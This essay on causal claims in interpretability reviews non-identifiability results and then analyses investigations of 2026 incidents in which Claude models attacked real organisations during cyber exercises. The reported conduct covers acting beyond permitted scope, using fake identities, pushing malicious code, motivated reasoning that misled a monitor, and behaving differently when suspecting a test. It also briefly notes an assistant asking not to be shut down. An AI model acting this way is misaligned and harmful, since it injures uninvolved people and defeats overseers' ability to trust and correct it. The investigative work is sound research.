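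In 2023 Wu and colleagues applied the search to Alpaca-7B, a chat model, on a task in which it had to say whether a price was between two others. Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that the study found matches with algorithms that have two yes-or-no variables. A natural choice is one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. The study was an early use of the method on a model with billions of weights, but finding one algorithm that fits doesn't rule out others.

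### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Counting the other explanations requires a network small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

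The researchers copied the two strategies people use on larger models. In one, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible part of the network with the rest removed and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for interpretations that labeled the neurons as logic gates and were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

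In the other strategy, they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that matched it. They tried only two algorithms for this network and found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. So the evidence didn't establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was carried out.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

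These counts probably overstate the problem for some purposes. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations, though few people would care which one was right. Apart from added noise, XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can match them all fairly easily. Training networks to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models do many things at once, which might also reduce the number, but they are vastly larger, which might increase it.

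Méloux and colleagues also tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. That seems reasonable, though we still don't know whether language models have the same problem.

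Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always help either. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two neurons, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The table compares this network with three explanations of it. If an explanation leaves out a neuron, that neuron always counts as 0.

| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, with $A$ set to 1 | $X=0$, with $B$ set to 1 |
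|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $A$ matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only $B$ matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the simplest one rules out "both", the correct one, and can't decide between the other two because they are mirror images. Setting each neuron separately rules out the two wrong explanations. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but here we knew which tests to add. In a large network, the backup routes may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

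### When any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. A network might encode a variable along a curve, and then no rotation would isolate it. The search could therefore be extended to use any reversible function.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this makes the test uninformative. Under their assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as the swapped values come from actual inputs. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer has, for every possible output, a state that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

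The adder shows roughly why. If the hidden state still determines all three inputs, a complicated enough function can recover them, compute $b + c$ and output the result as one of its coordinates. After a swap, the inverse function only has to return some state that leads to the required sum. The experimenter's function computes $b + c$, so the network itself may never have done so.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a search would find such a function, since the proof shows only that one exists. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With a flexible nonlinear function, the IIA was 100% even for models with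 random weights, which can't do the task.

The rotation search gave more plausible results. In the largest model, its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition many people would have that this is a reason to use only rotations, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

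In another experiment, the nonlinear match failed when tested on names that were not used in the search. This suggests that much of its earlier success came from memorising details of the training names, and that testing on new names is more informative than a high IIA on familiar material.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and draw a similar lesson from it. They compare it to an old philosophical argument that almost any physical system performs almost any computation if we can interpret its states however we like. They think an elaborate match is still real, because it would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms, but that it is a poor explanation unless it also predicts what the network will do in new cases. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear methods helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task,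 such as the Alpaca task with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

Geiger and colleagues also knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But most researchers have searched only with linear methods, which weakens this support for rotations.

### What random networks can show

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

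*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases from research on neural networks. Several popular methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

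$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies with a score at least as high}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 out of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which would usually not count as statistically significant. Twenty copies are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained network, since $p$ is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this to probes for three properties:

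- *Sentiment of film reviews.* Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies.
- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers beat the randomised copies.
- *Locations of places.* In a small Pythia model, the vectors for the words in place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After random layers, a probe could still recover about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than that.

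The comparison with a random network measures what training added beyond what was already in the text, so the trained layers may still contain the information despite the negative results. For example, a review that contains the word "terrible" is probably negative, and a random network preserves enough information about the review's words for a probe to detect this.

The same control is useful for causal methods. If a nonlinear search reaches 100% on random weights, reaching 100% on a trained model provides no evidence. Passing the control shows only that a result depends on training, and many explanations of the trained network could still pass, as they did for XOR.

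### Refusal at three levels

The refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, part of which came up earlier, covers all three of Pearl's levels:

| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism |
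| Counterfactual | A certain change would have made the model refuse one harmful request that it granted | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work for other requests |

A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggested that papers often word a conclusion as if it came from a lower row than their evidence. Steering, for example, lets researchers influence whether a model refuses. Joshi and colleagues want further evidence before anyone says that the model "has a refusal variable", such as evidence that the steering vector also works on other kinds of text and combines properly with the model's other computations.

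Even the right kind of evidence may fit several explanations. An intervention that succeeds at one layer doesn't show that the layer was necessary, since intervening on other parts of the network might have worked just as well.

### Running the same input again

Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the counterfactual level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An obvious reply is that, unlike a doctor with a patient, anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with any activation changed and everything else unchanged.

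For questions about activations, this reply seems right. To find out whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request, researchers can make the change and read the new probabilities. Assumptions about noise matter only if the question is about the exact words the model would have sampled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that a fully specified network, set of inputs and intervention determine a single effect, which researchers can compute. The paper counts this as an advantage that interpretability has over other sciences.

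Rerunning a model with an activation changed cannot show which human concept the activation stands for. If the change makes the model refuse, the activation might represent that a request is harmful, that it is illegal, or that the user seems hostile. The effect of the change is the same under each label. Telling the labels apart requires prompts where only some of these concepts apply, such as a polite request for something harmful but legal.

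Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up won't distinguish them, but a magnet will. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts researchers use, no analysis of those texts will show which of the two a direction represents.

Researchers can write new prompts to separate any two concepts they have thought of, which is an advantage over studying patients. But they may not have thought of the concept that matters, and the model may use a category that people have no word for.

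Millière and Buckner list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for saying that an activation represents a feature. The activation must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and it must be possible for the model to represent the feature wrongly. Interventions provide good evidence for the second condition, but the third is harder to establish with them.

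Geiger and colleagues explain why with the network that compares pairs. Suppose it gives a wrong answer because it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. We could say that its internal state represents "same" and is wrong about this pair, or that it represents "same, or this particular pair" and is correct. The second description fits every intervention at least as well as the first because it includes the exception. Most people would still prefer the first because it is simpler and explains the wrong answer as an error. That preference may well be justified, for instance if the simpler description also predicts new cases better, but swapping activations on the known inputs can't show that it is.

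### Stating the assumptions

Since the evidence alone doesn't select one explanation, researchers who claim to have found *the* mechanism are relying on assumptions. Lin and Liu want them to say which. Their proposal comes from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect normally state the conditions under which their data would reveal it. A paper that makes a causal claim about a network's internals should:

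1. say in the abstract that the claim is causal,
2. name the strategy that is meant to support it,
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section,
4. test at least one of them, or say what finding would count against it, and
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

One assumption behind activation patching is that the patch doesn't switch on a route that is normally dormant. One assumption behind distributed alignment search is that the match it finds is genuine, not an artefact of the optimisation. According to Lin and Liu, the Alpaca study never stated this assumption explicitly. They object in particular to papers that present a good score, such as a high IIA, as an argument for the assumption. We would expect a high score if the explanation were right, but Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores from random networks.

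Lin and Liu also checked how often papers meet the standard. None of the ten well-known papers they checked had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight at least partly treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two. A larger check of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two readers looked only at titles, abstracts and similar details, so they were unlikely to find one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. The smaller check is better evidence, but it relied on one reader and a hand-picked sample.

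The case for disclosing assumptions doesn't depend much on these numbers, because a stated assumption gives critics something to test. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, a well-known 2023 study used patching to identify a circuit in GPT-2 for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. A year later, other researchers showed that patching can produce the expected behaviour through a direction on which the behaviour doesn't normally depend. If the original study had listed as an assumption that patching didn't work through such a direction, reviewers would have had a reason to ask about it. Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk that authors will paste in a standard list of assumptions without thinking about it.

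### When several explanations are good enough

If all the explanations that pass the tests give the same predictions about what a model will do, it may not matter which one is right, and finding a unique explanation may not be worth the effort. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so engineers can use either one.

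How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest the following minimum requirements, though they regard it as an open question what is enough in practice:

| Purpose | What the explanation has to get right |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | Little: any rotation, stretching or shift of the true variables will do, because a straight boundary between the classes stays straight |
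| Steering a model towards a concept | Which group of directions belongs to the concept, but not the role of each direction within the group |
| Editing a single piece of knowledge | Each variable separately |

On this view, a steering vector can be useful even if it mixes several aspects of politeness, but a knowledge edit with similar mixing would change facts that should have stayed the same.

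The reply works only if the remaining explanations agree on the cases of interest. In the network with two neurons, "only $A$ matters" and "only $B$ matters" predict the same outputs for every ordinary input, so either can be used to predict those outputs. But neither can be relied on to decide whether removing $A$ would stop a behaviour, because the first predicts that it would and the second predicts no effect. For such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, which here means reporting that either neuron is enough.

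New inputs can also separate explanations. The swap into (1, 2, 3) could not distinguish the three hypotheses about the adder, but testing on (1, 3, 5) could. Joshi and colleagues give this as their main reason for caring about identifiability even when a method seems to work. Steering vectors and probes that perform well on the texts used to develop them often do worse on other texts. A vector that induces refusal on 500 test prompts may be enough for an experiment with similar prompts. But a developer who relies on it to stop a new kind of attack needs the explanations that fit those 500 prompts to make the same prediction about the attack. The developer can't be sure that they do without testing such attacks or assuming something about how the model represents them.

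## Investigations of real incidents

In the summer of 2026, several developers had to explain attacks that their models had carried out. Nobody had designed these attacks as experiments. Investigators started with only a transcript of what a model had read, written and done, and had to infer the causes from it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents from tests of its Claude models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and in each incident a model attacked the systems of real organisations unrelated to the exercise.

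### A first account based on stated beliefs

In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. In their written reasoning, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this account in September. It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards concluding that the environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

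One reason for the change was a comparison involving Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. The researchers showed each result of the model's commands to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

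The copies in this comparison lacked the earlier text, but they were also asked a direct question, which the model in the incident was not. Some of the gap may therefore come from the question. The 72% is harder to explain this way, because in those cases the model did take a position.

The stated belief also affected a monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts for reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left the commands and their results. The reasoning had evidently made the monitor treat the actions as harmless. The researchers had to change the transcript and run Mythos 5 again to find out whether the reasoning also led to the attack.

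### Editing the transcript of Claude Mythos 5

The researchers applied resampling to a transcript of nearly 1,900 actions rather than a short chain of thought. They edited the last turn before an action of interest or inserted a new one, for instance to make the setting look more real or more fake. As the model continued, another Claude model simulated plausible results for its commands, so nothing reached the internet. A language model then graded the resulting reasoning and actions.

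Anthropic did this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing malicious software. The edits added details such as genuine or fake security certificates.

With signs at action 67 that the setting was real, the model said it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whether the signs pointed to a real setting, a fake one or neither. At action 58, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%.

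If belief in the simulation had made the harmful actions acceptable, weakening that belief should have made them rarer. The result resembles that of the blackmail experiment described earlier, in which sentences about survival seemed to show the motive, but removing them made almost no difference.

"This might be real" is arguably only a hedge, and the model may still have considered a simulation more likely and acted on that belief. Anthropic would call this reckless, since even a modest chance of harming strangers is a reason to stop and check, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't rule out that the model believed it was probably in one.

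The model's description of its setting also depends on how one asks. After some of the edited runs, the researchers also asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. Only 17% of answers acknowledged this possibility with signs of a real setting, compared with 10% without edits and 3% with signs of a fake setting. These figures pool both points in the transcript, and the uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap.

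A blunter edit did change the behaviour. When the researchers added a line to the last result saying that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica, the model never published the software by its original route. In 22% of runs, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Anthropic found it concerning that only unambiguous evidence worked. But the added line may differ from the weaker signs in more than strength. Real servers don't normally include a line about not being replicas, so the model may have taken it as a message from the people running the exercise and followed it as an instruction rather than treating it as evidence.

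### Reminders that lose their effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued its course of action largely because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between this message and the point where they let it continue.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
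|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined in depth. This matters for anyone who relies on instructions at the start of a long task, because three turns is a very small part of a transcript this long.

The decline is more certain than its cause. Mythos 5 never received the reminder in the real incident, so if the three turns after it came from the original transcript, they make the model appear to have ignored it. A model continuing this text may follow that example. The reminder is also further back, and the model may give less weight to older text regardless of what follows it. Putting three turns of harmless activity after the reminder instead would help separate these explanations.

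Another result supports the idea that the text in a model's context shapes its judgement. The researchers stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility most often shortly after it committed to its plan, in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model carried out the plan around action 1,400.

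Later the share jumped back to about 40%, right after a compaction. In a compaction, the model summarizes its work so far because the transcript has become too long, then continues from the summary. The outside world hadn't changed, so the change in wording probably caused the jump. But the share had fallen to near zero after the earlier compaction, so a summary doesn't reliably restore caution.

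Momentum, a model's tendency to continue what is already in its context, also complicates every experiment of this kind. A model that resumes at action 67 has 66 earlier actions in its context, and these may partly explain what it does next. Anthropic therefore warns that such runs don't measure how often a model would start the same behaviour on its own.

### Similar attacks with different causes

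Another of the incidents involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. After losing access to its assigned target, the model used about 50,000 tokens to reason about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a sealed replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

This looks like good behaviour, although it came late. To check, Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, for up to ten actions each time. In some conditions, the researchers prefilled the model's reasoning, meaning that they wrote the beginning of it themselves.

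| Change | Runs in which the model de-escalated |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and other details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the setting is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the setting is real | 100% |

The original outcome was therefore rare, so the fake details could lower its rate only slightly. The rise to 100% is much stronger evidence. The neutral statement is a useful control because it shows that inserting text can raise the rate by itself. It more than doubled the rate but left it far below 100%.

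It is unclear how long the model would have continued in the other 94.5% of runs. If every further stretch of ten actions had its own independent 5.5% chance of stopping the attack, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 43\%$$

But if something that stays in the text causes the runs that continue to do so, the chance may never grow much beyond 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

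The researchers put the decisive words in different places for the two models, so the experiments don't quite show that the research model cared whether its targets were real and Mythos 5 did not. Most of the signs Mythos 5 saw were in the results of commands, which it could explain away. The research model's prefilled statement was already part of its own reasoning, and a language model tends to continue in line with what it has just written.

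Another experiment showed that the attack happened partly because the research model could not end an impossible task without penalty, a cause unrelated to realism. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it do so, it gave up in every run within four turns of losing its target.

Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the third incident, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed how often the model acted against the target (67% of runs, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read data. A firm message in the user's turn reduced it to zero. This model's behaviour therefore depended on whether access was permitted rather than on how real the target looked. Someone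 who had read the three attacks without running any edits could easily have given them all the same explanation.

These percentages describe how a model continues one transcript from a point the researchers chose. More runs make them more precise, but they still come from a single transcript per incident. The September assessment examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in much less depth.

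The graders are also language models, and Anthropic could not check all of their verdicts by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions. This is reasonable as long as the edit doesn't influence the grader. A grader that reads "live host on the public internet" might judge the next command more harshly than it would without that line.

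### Turning activations into text

If Mythos 5 wrote that its setting was simulated while its activations contained signs that the setting was real, the written reasoning would not reliably show what the model had computed. Anthropic looked for such mismatches with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into another form and learns to rebuild the input from that form. An NLA converts an activation into a paragraph of ordinary text meant to explain it.

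In 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's text indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding reasoning did. In one case, the reasoning referred to a simulated payment page, while the NLA's text described a real one that had just loaded.

A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" were prominent slightly more often where the reasoning described the setting as simulated (11.6% of positions) than in a matched control (8.2%).

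Anthropic considers this weak evidence. NLAs can confabulate fluent descriptions of things that are not in the activation, and the template lens only scores single words. The results are inconclusive by themselves and matter mainly because they agree with the other experiments.

"Real" in an NLA's text may mean only that a page had loaded properly, not that it belonged to the outside world. It would help to know how often NLAs also produce the word "real" when the setting is simulated. Even an accurate description, like a successful probe, is evidence only of association.

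The NLA descriptions also suggested that Mythos 5 was rationalising in its answers to follow-up questions. A stable signal appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the NLA may instead have just described the text the model was writing, which argued that its setting was simulated.

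Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It has more doubts about resampling and interpretability tools, whose results depend on the details of how researchers use them. For questions about causes, it seems wrong to rank resampling lower. The July account went wrong by relying on the written reasoning, and the edits showed that statements and actions could differ.

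### Two inquiries into a separate incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had its own incident in July 2026, during a capture-the-flag exercise for which it had deliberately given models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real maintainer's software project.

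In an August statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI and Anthropic published separate inquiries on the same day in October. They had shared findings while working on them, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

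In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (AISI, 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues edited the compaction summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, rather than the transcript itself. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then either continued its task for up to 50 turns with simulated results or answered a direct question.

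Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope when given about four clarifications, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not all the runs counted as continuing ended in a harmful action.

Here, 16 clarifications were not enough to end the original plan, although one unambiguous line was enough in Anthropic's September experiment. This may be partly because that line was in the latest result, whereas the clarifications were in a summary that also contained the plan and could be followed by many new turns. The edits also contradicted other parts of the summary, and Mythos 5 discussed the contradiction in its reasoning in one run. But the two incidents differ in so many ways that this explanation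 is only a guess.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities in this incident "a severe form of dishonesty". In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment.

### Answering one way and acting another

Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. Six of the seven in their main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

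These answers do not prove that the models knowingly harmed people. The answers and the attacks come from different runs, and asking a question is itself an intervention, because it makes the model address something it might otherwise have ignored. In the runs where models attacked, harm to real people or systems came up in the reasoning in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model, so many of these attacks may have involved no thought about harm.

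Inattention can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior, though. In the September assessment, Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted that harm was possible. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that the setting was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Both organisations think Mythos 5's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers have such a file. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date, although that was the correct year.

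All the invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers see this as a sign of bias, but one would expect some imbalance even from an unbiased model, because the maintainer was real and sound arguments could support the opposite view. A matching test with a simulated maintainer would show whether Mythos 5 argues badly only when doing so helps with the task. The comparison between models is better evidence of bias, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models that faced the same question.

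### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations also built simulated exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was. AISI measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
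|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 was the worst in both. For Opus 5, the rates differ by a factor of about 30, so neither is a good estimate of how often it would behave this way in ordinary use. Anthropic's definition was broader, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the October inquiries reached different conclusions about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. In September, Anthropic had already credited changes in training, although it had found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. AISI's position is more cautious than XenoSpectrum's account suggests, as Järviniemi and colleagues hold that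 their results can't separate the two explanations.

The newer Anthropic models reasoned much more often that the exercise might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so a low attack rate may reflect their suspicion that they are being tested.

A model can also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct, and this seems to have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was fake. An unrealistic exercise can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it would be in real use. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main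 replay of the incident. In their broader exercise, the model stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

These are correlations between what models wrote and what they did, and the experience with Mythos 5 is a reason not to assume that a model's written suspicion caused its action. A more direct experiment would add or remove signs of an alignment test while keeping the rest of the exercise the same. If the newer models behaved equally well without those signs, the case that better training explains their behavior would be much stronger. This experiment would be difficult because nobody has a complete list of the signs that models use to recognize a test, and a newer model may notice some that the researchers left in by accident.

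## What a correct causal explanation leaves unanswered

Suppose Anthropic's experiments identified the cause correctly, and Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack because its transcript contained no unambiguous statement that the servers were real. Anthropic would then know which statement stops the attack. It still wouldn't know why training had produced a model that needs such a blunt statement, or whether any state inside the model represents "this is real". The organisations that the model attacked might want a different kind of answer. Each of these is an explanation gap, and the usual reply is to propose another intervention, which works better for some gaps than for others.

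### Removing part of the training data

The most direct way to find out where a behaviour came from is to retrain the model without the suspected data and compare the two models. This is a training-data counterfactual. Training runs also differ by chance, for instance in the order of the texts, so a fair comparison needs several runs with the data and several without it. For a large model, even one extra run is usually too expensive.

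Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied this older statistical tool to neural networks in 2017. It assumes that training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now let one example $z$ count slightly more, by adding $\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ to this average. The slope of the new total must be zero at its own minimum, which for small $\varepsilon$ gives

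$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. For any measure of behaviour $f$, such as the log-probability of a refusal, the estimated change is therefore

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

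A model with a single weight, $\theta$, shows how accurate the estimate is. Its training examples are 2, 4 and 9, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, so the best value of $\theta$ is the average, 5. For the example 9, the gradient is −4 and $H$ is 1, so with three examples the formula predicts that removing it will lower $\theta$ by 4/3, to about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3, so the formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change. In this model, the error from removing one example disappears as the number of examples grows, but removing a large share of them at once still produces a large error. When half the data is removed, the formula predicts only half the true change.

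For a language model, $H$ has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test case, an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training text merely shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the assistant's reply. For the largest model, the most influential text was about survival and humanlike emotions in AI systems. But a text's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases were in the reverse order of those in the test case, much as ROME's edits failed on reversed facts.

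A high influence score is a reason to suspect that a text caused a model's behaviour, but only retraining without the text can confirm it. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for neural networks, influence estimates often disagree with full retraining. They better match the result of starting from the trained weights and adjusting the importance of one example, while penalising large changes to the weights and to the model's other predictions. Testing texts one at a time can also miss redundant causes. If a thousand documents train the model to do the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they may be the whole cause.

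The formula also assumes a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards success, the model writes much of the text it learns from. Removing one early task would change what the model writes in all the later ones, which the formula doesn't account for.

### The search for a root cause of biased reasoning

For its September assessment, Anthropic examined its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series to find the source of the biased reasoning it had seen in Mythos 5. It found no definitive root cause. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but the rate didn't rise during training. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training exercises don't directly reward biased reasoning. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that wasn't used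 in training, and Anthropic thinks this may explain some of the improvement in its newest models.

The flat rate is fairly weak evidence, because rewards could be sustaining a habit that would otherwise have faded, or some exercises could encourage it while others discourage it. The result for the added exercises is stronger, because the researchers changed the training and observed what followed, but it identifies a remedy rather than an origin. Aspirin relieves headaches, but nobody thinks that headaches come from a lack of aspirin. Woodward's account allows absences to be causes, so the shortage of alignment exercises does count as a cause of the biased reasoning. But someone who asks where the tendency came from usually wants to know what gave rise to it, and this result doesn't establish that.

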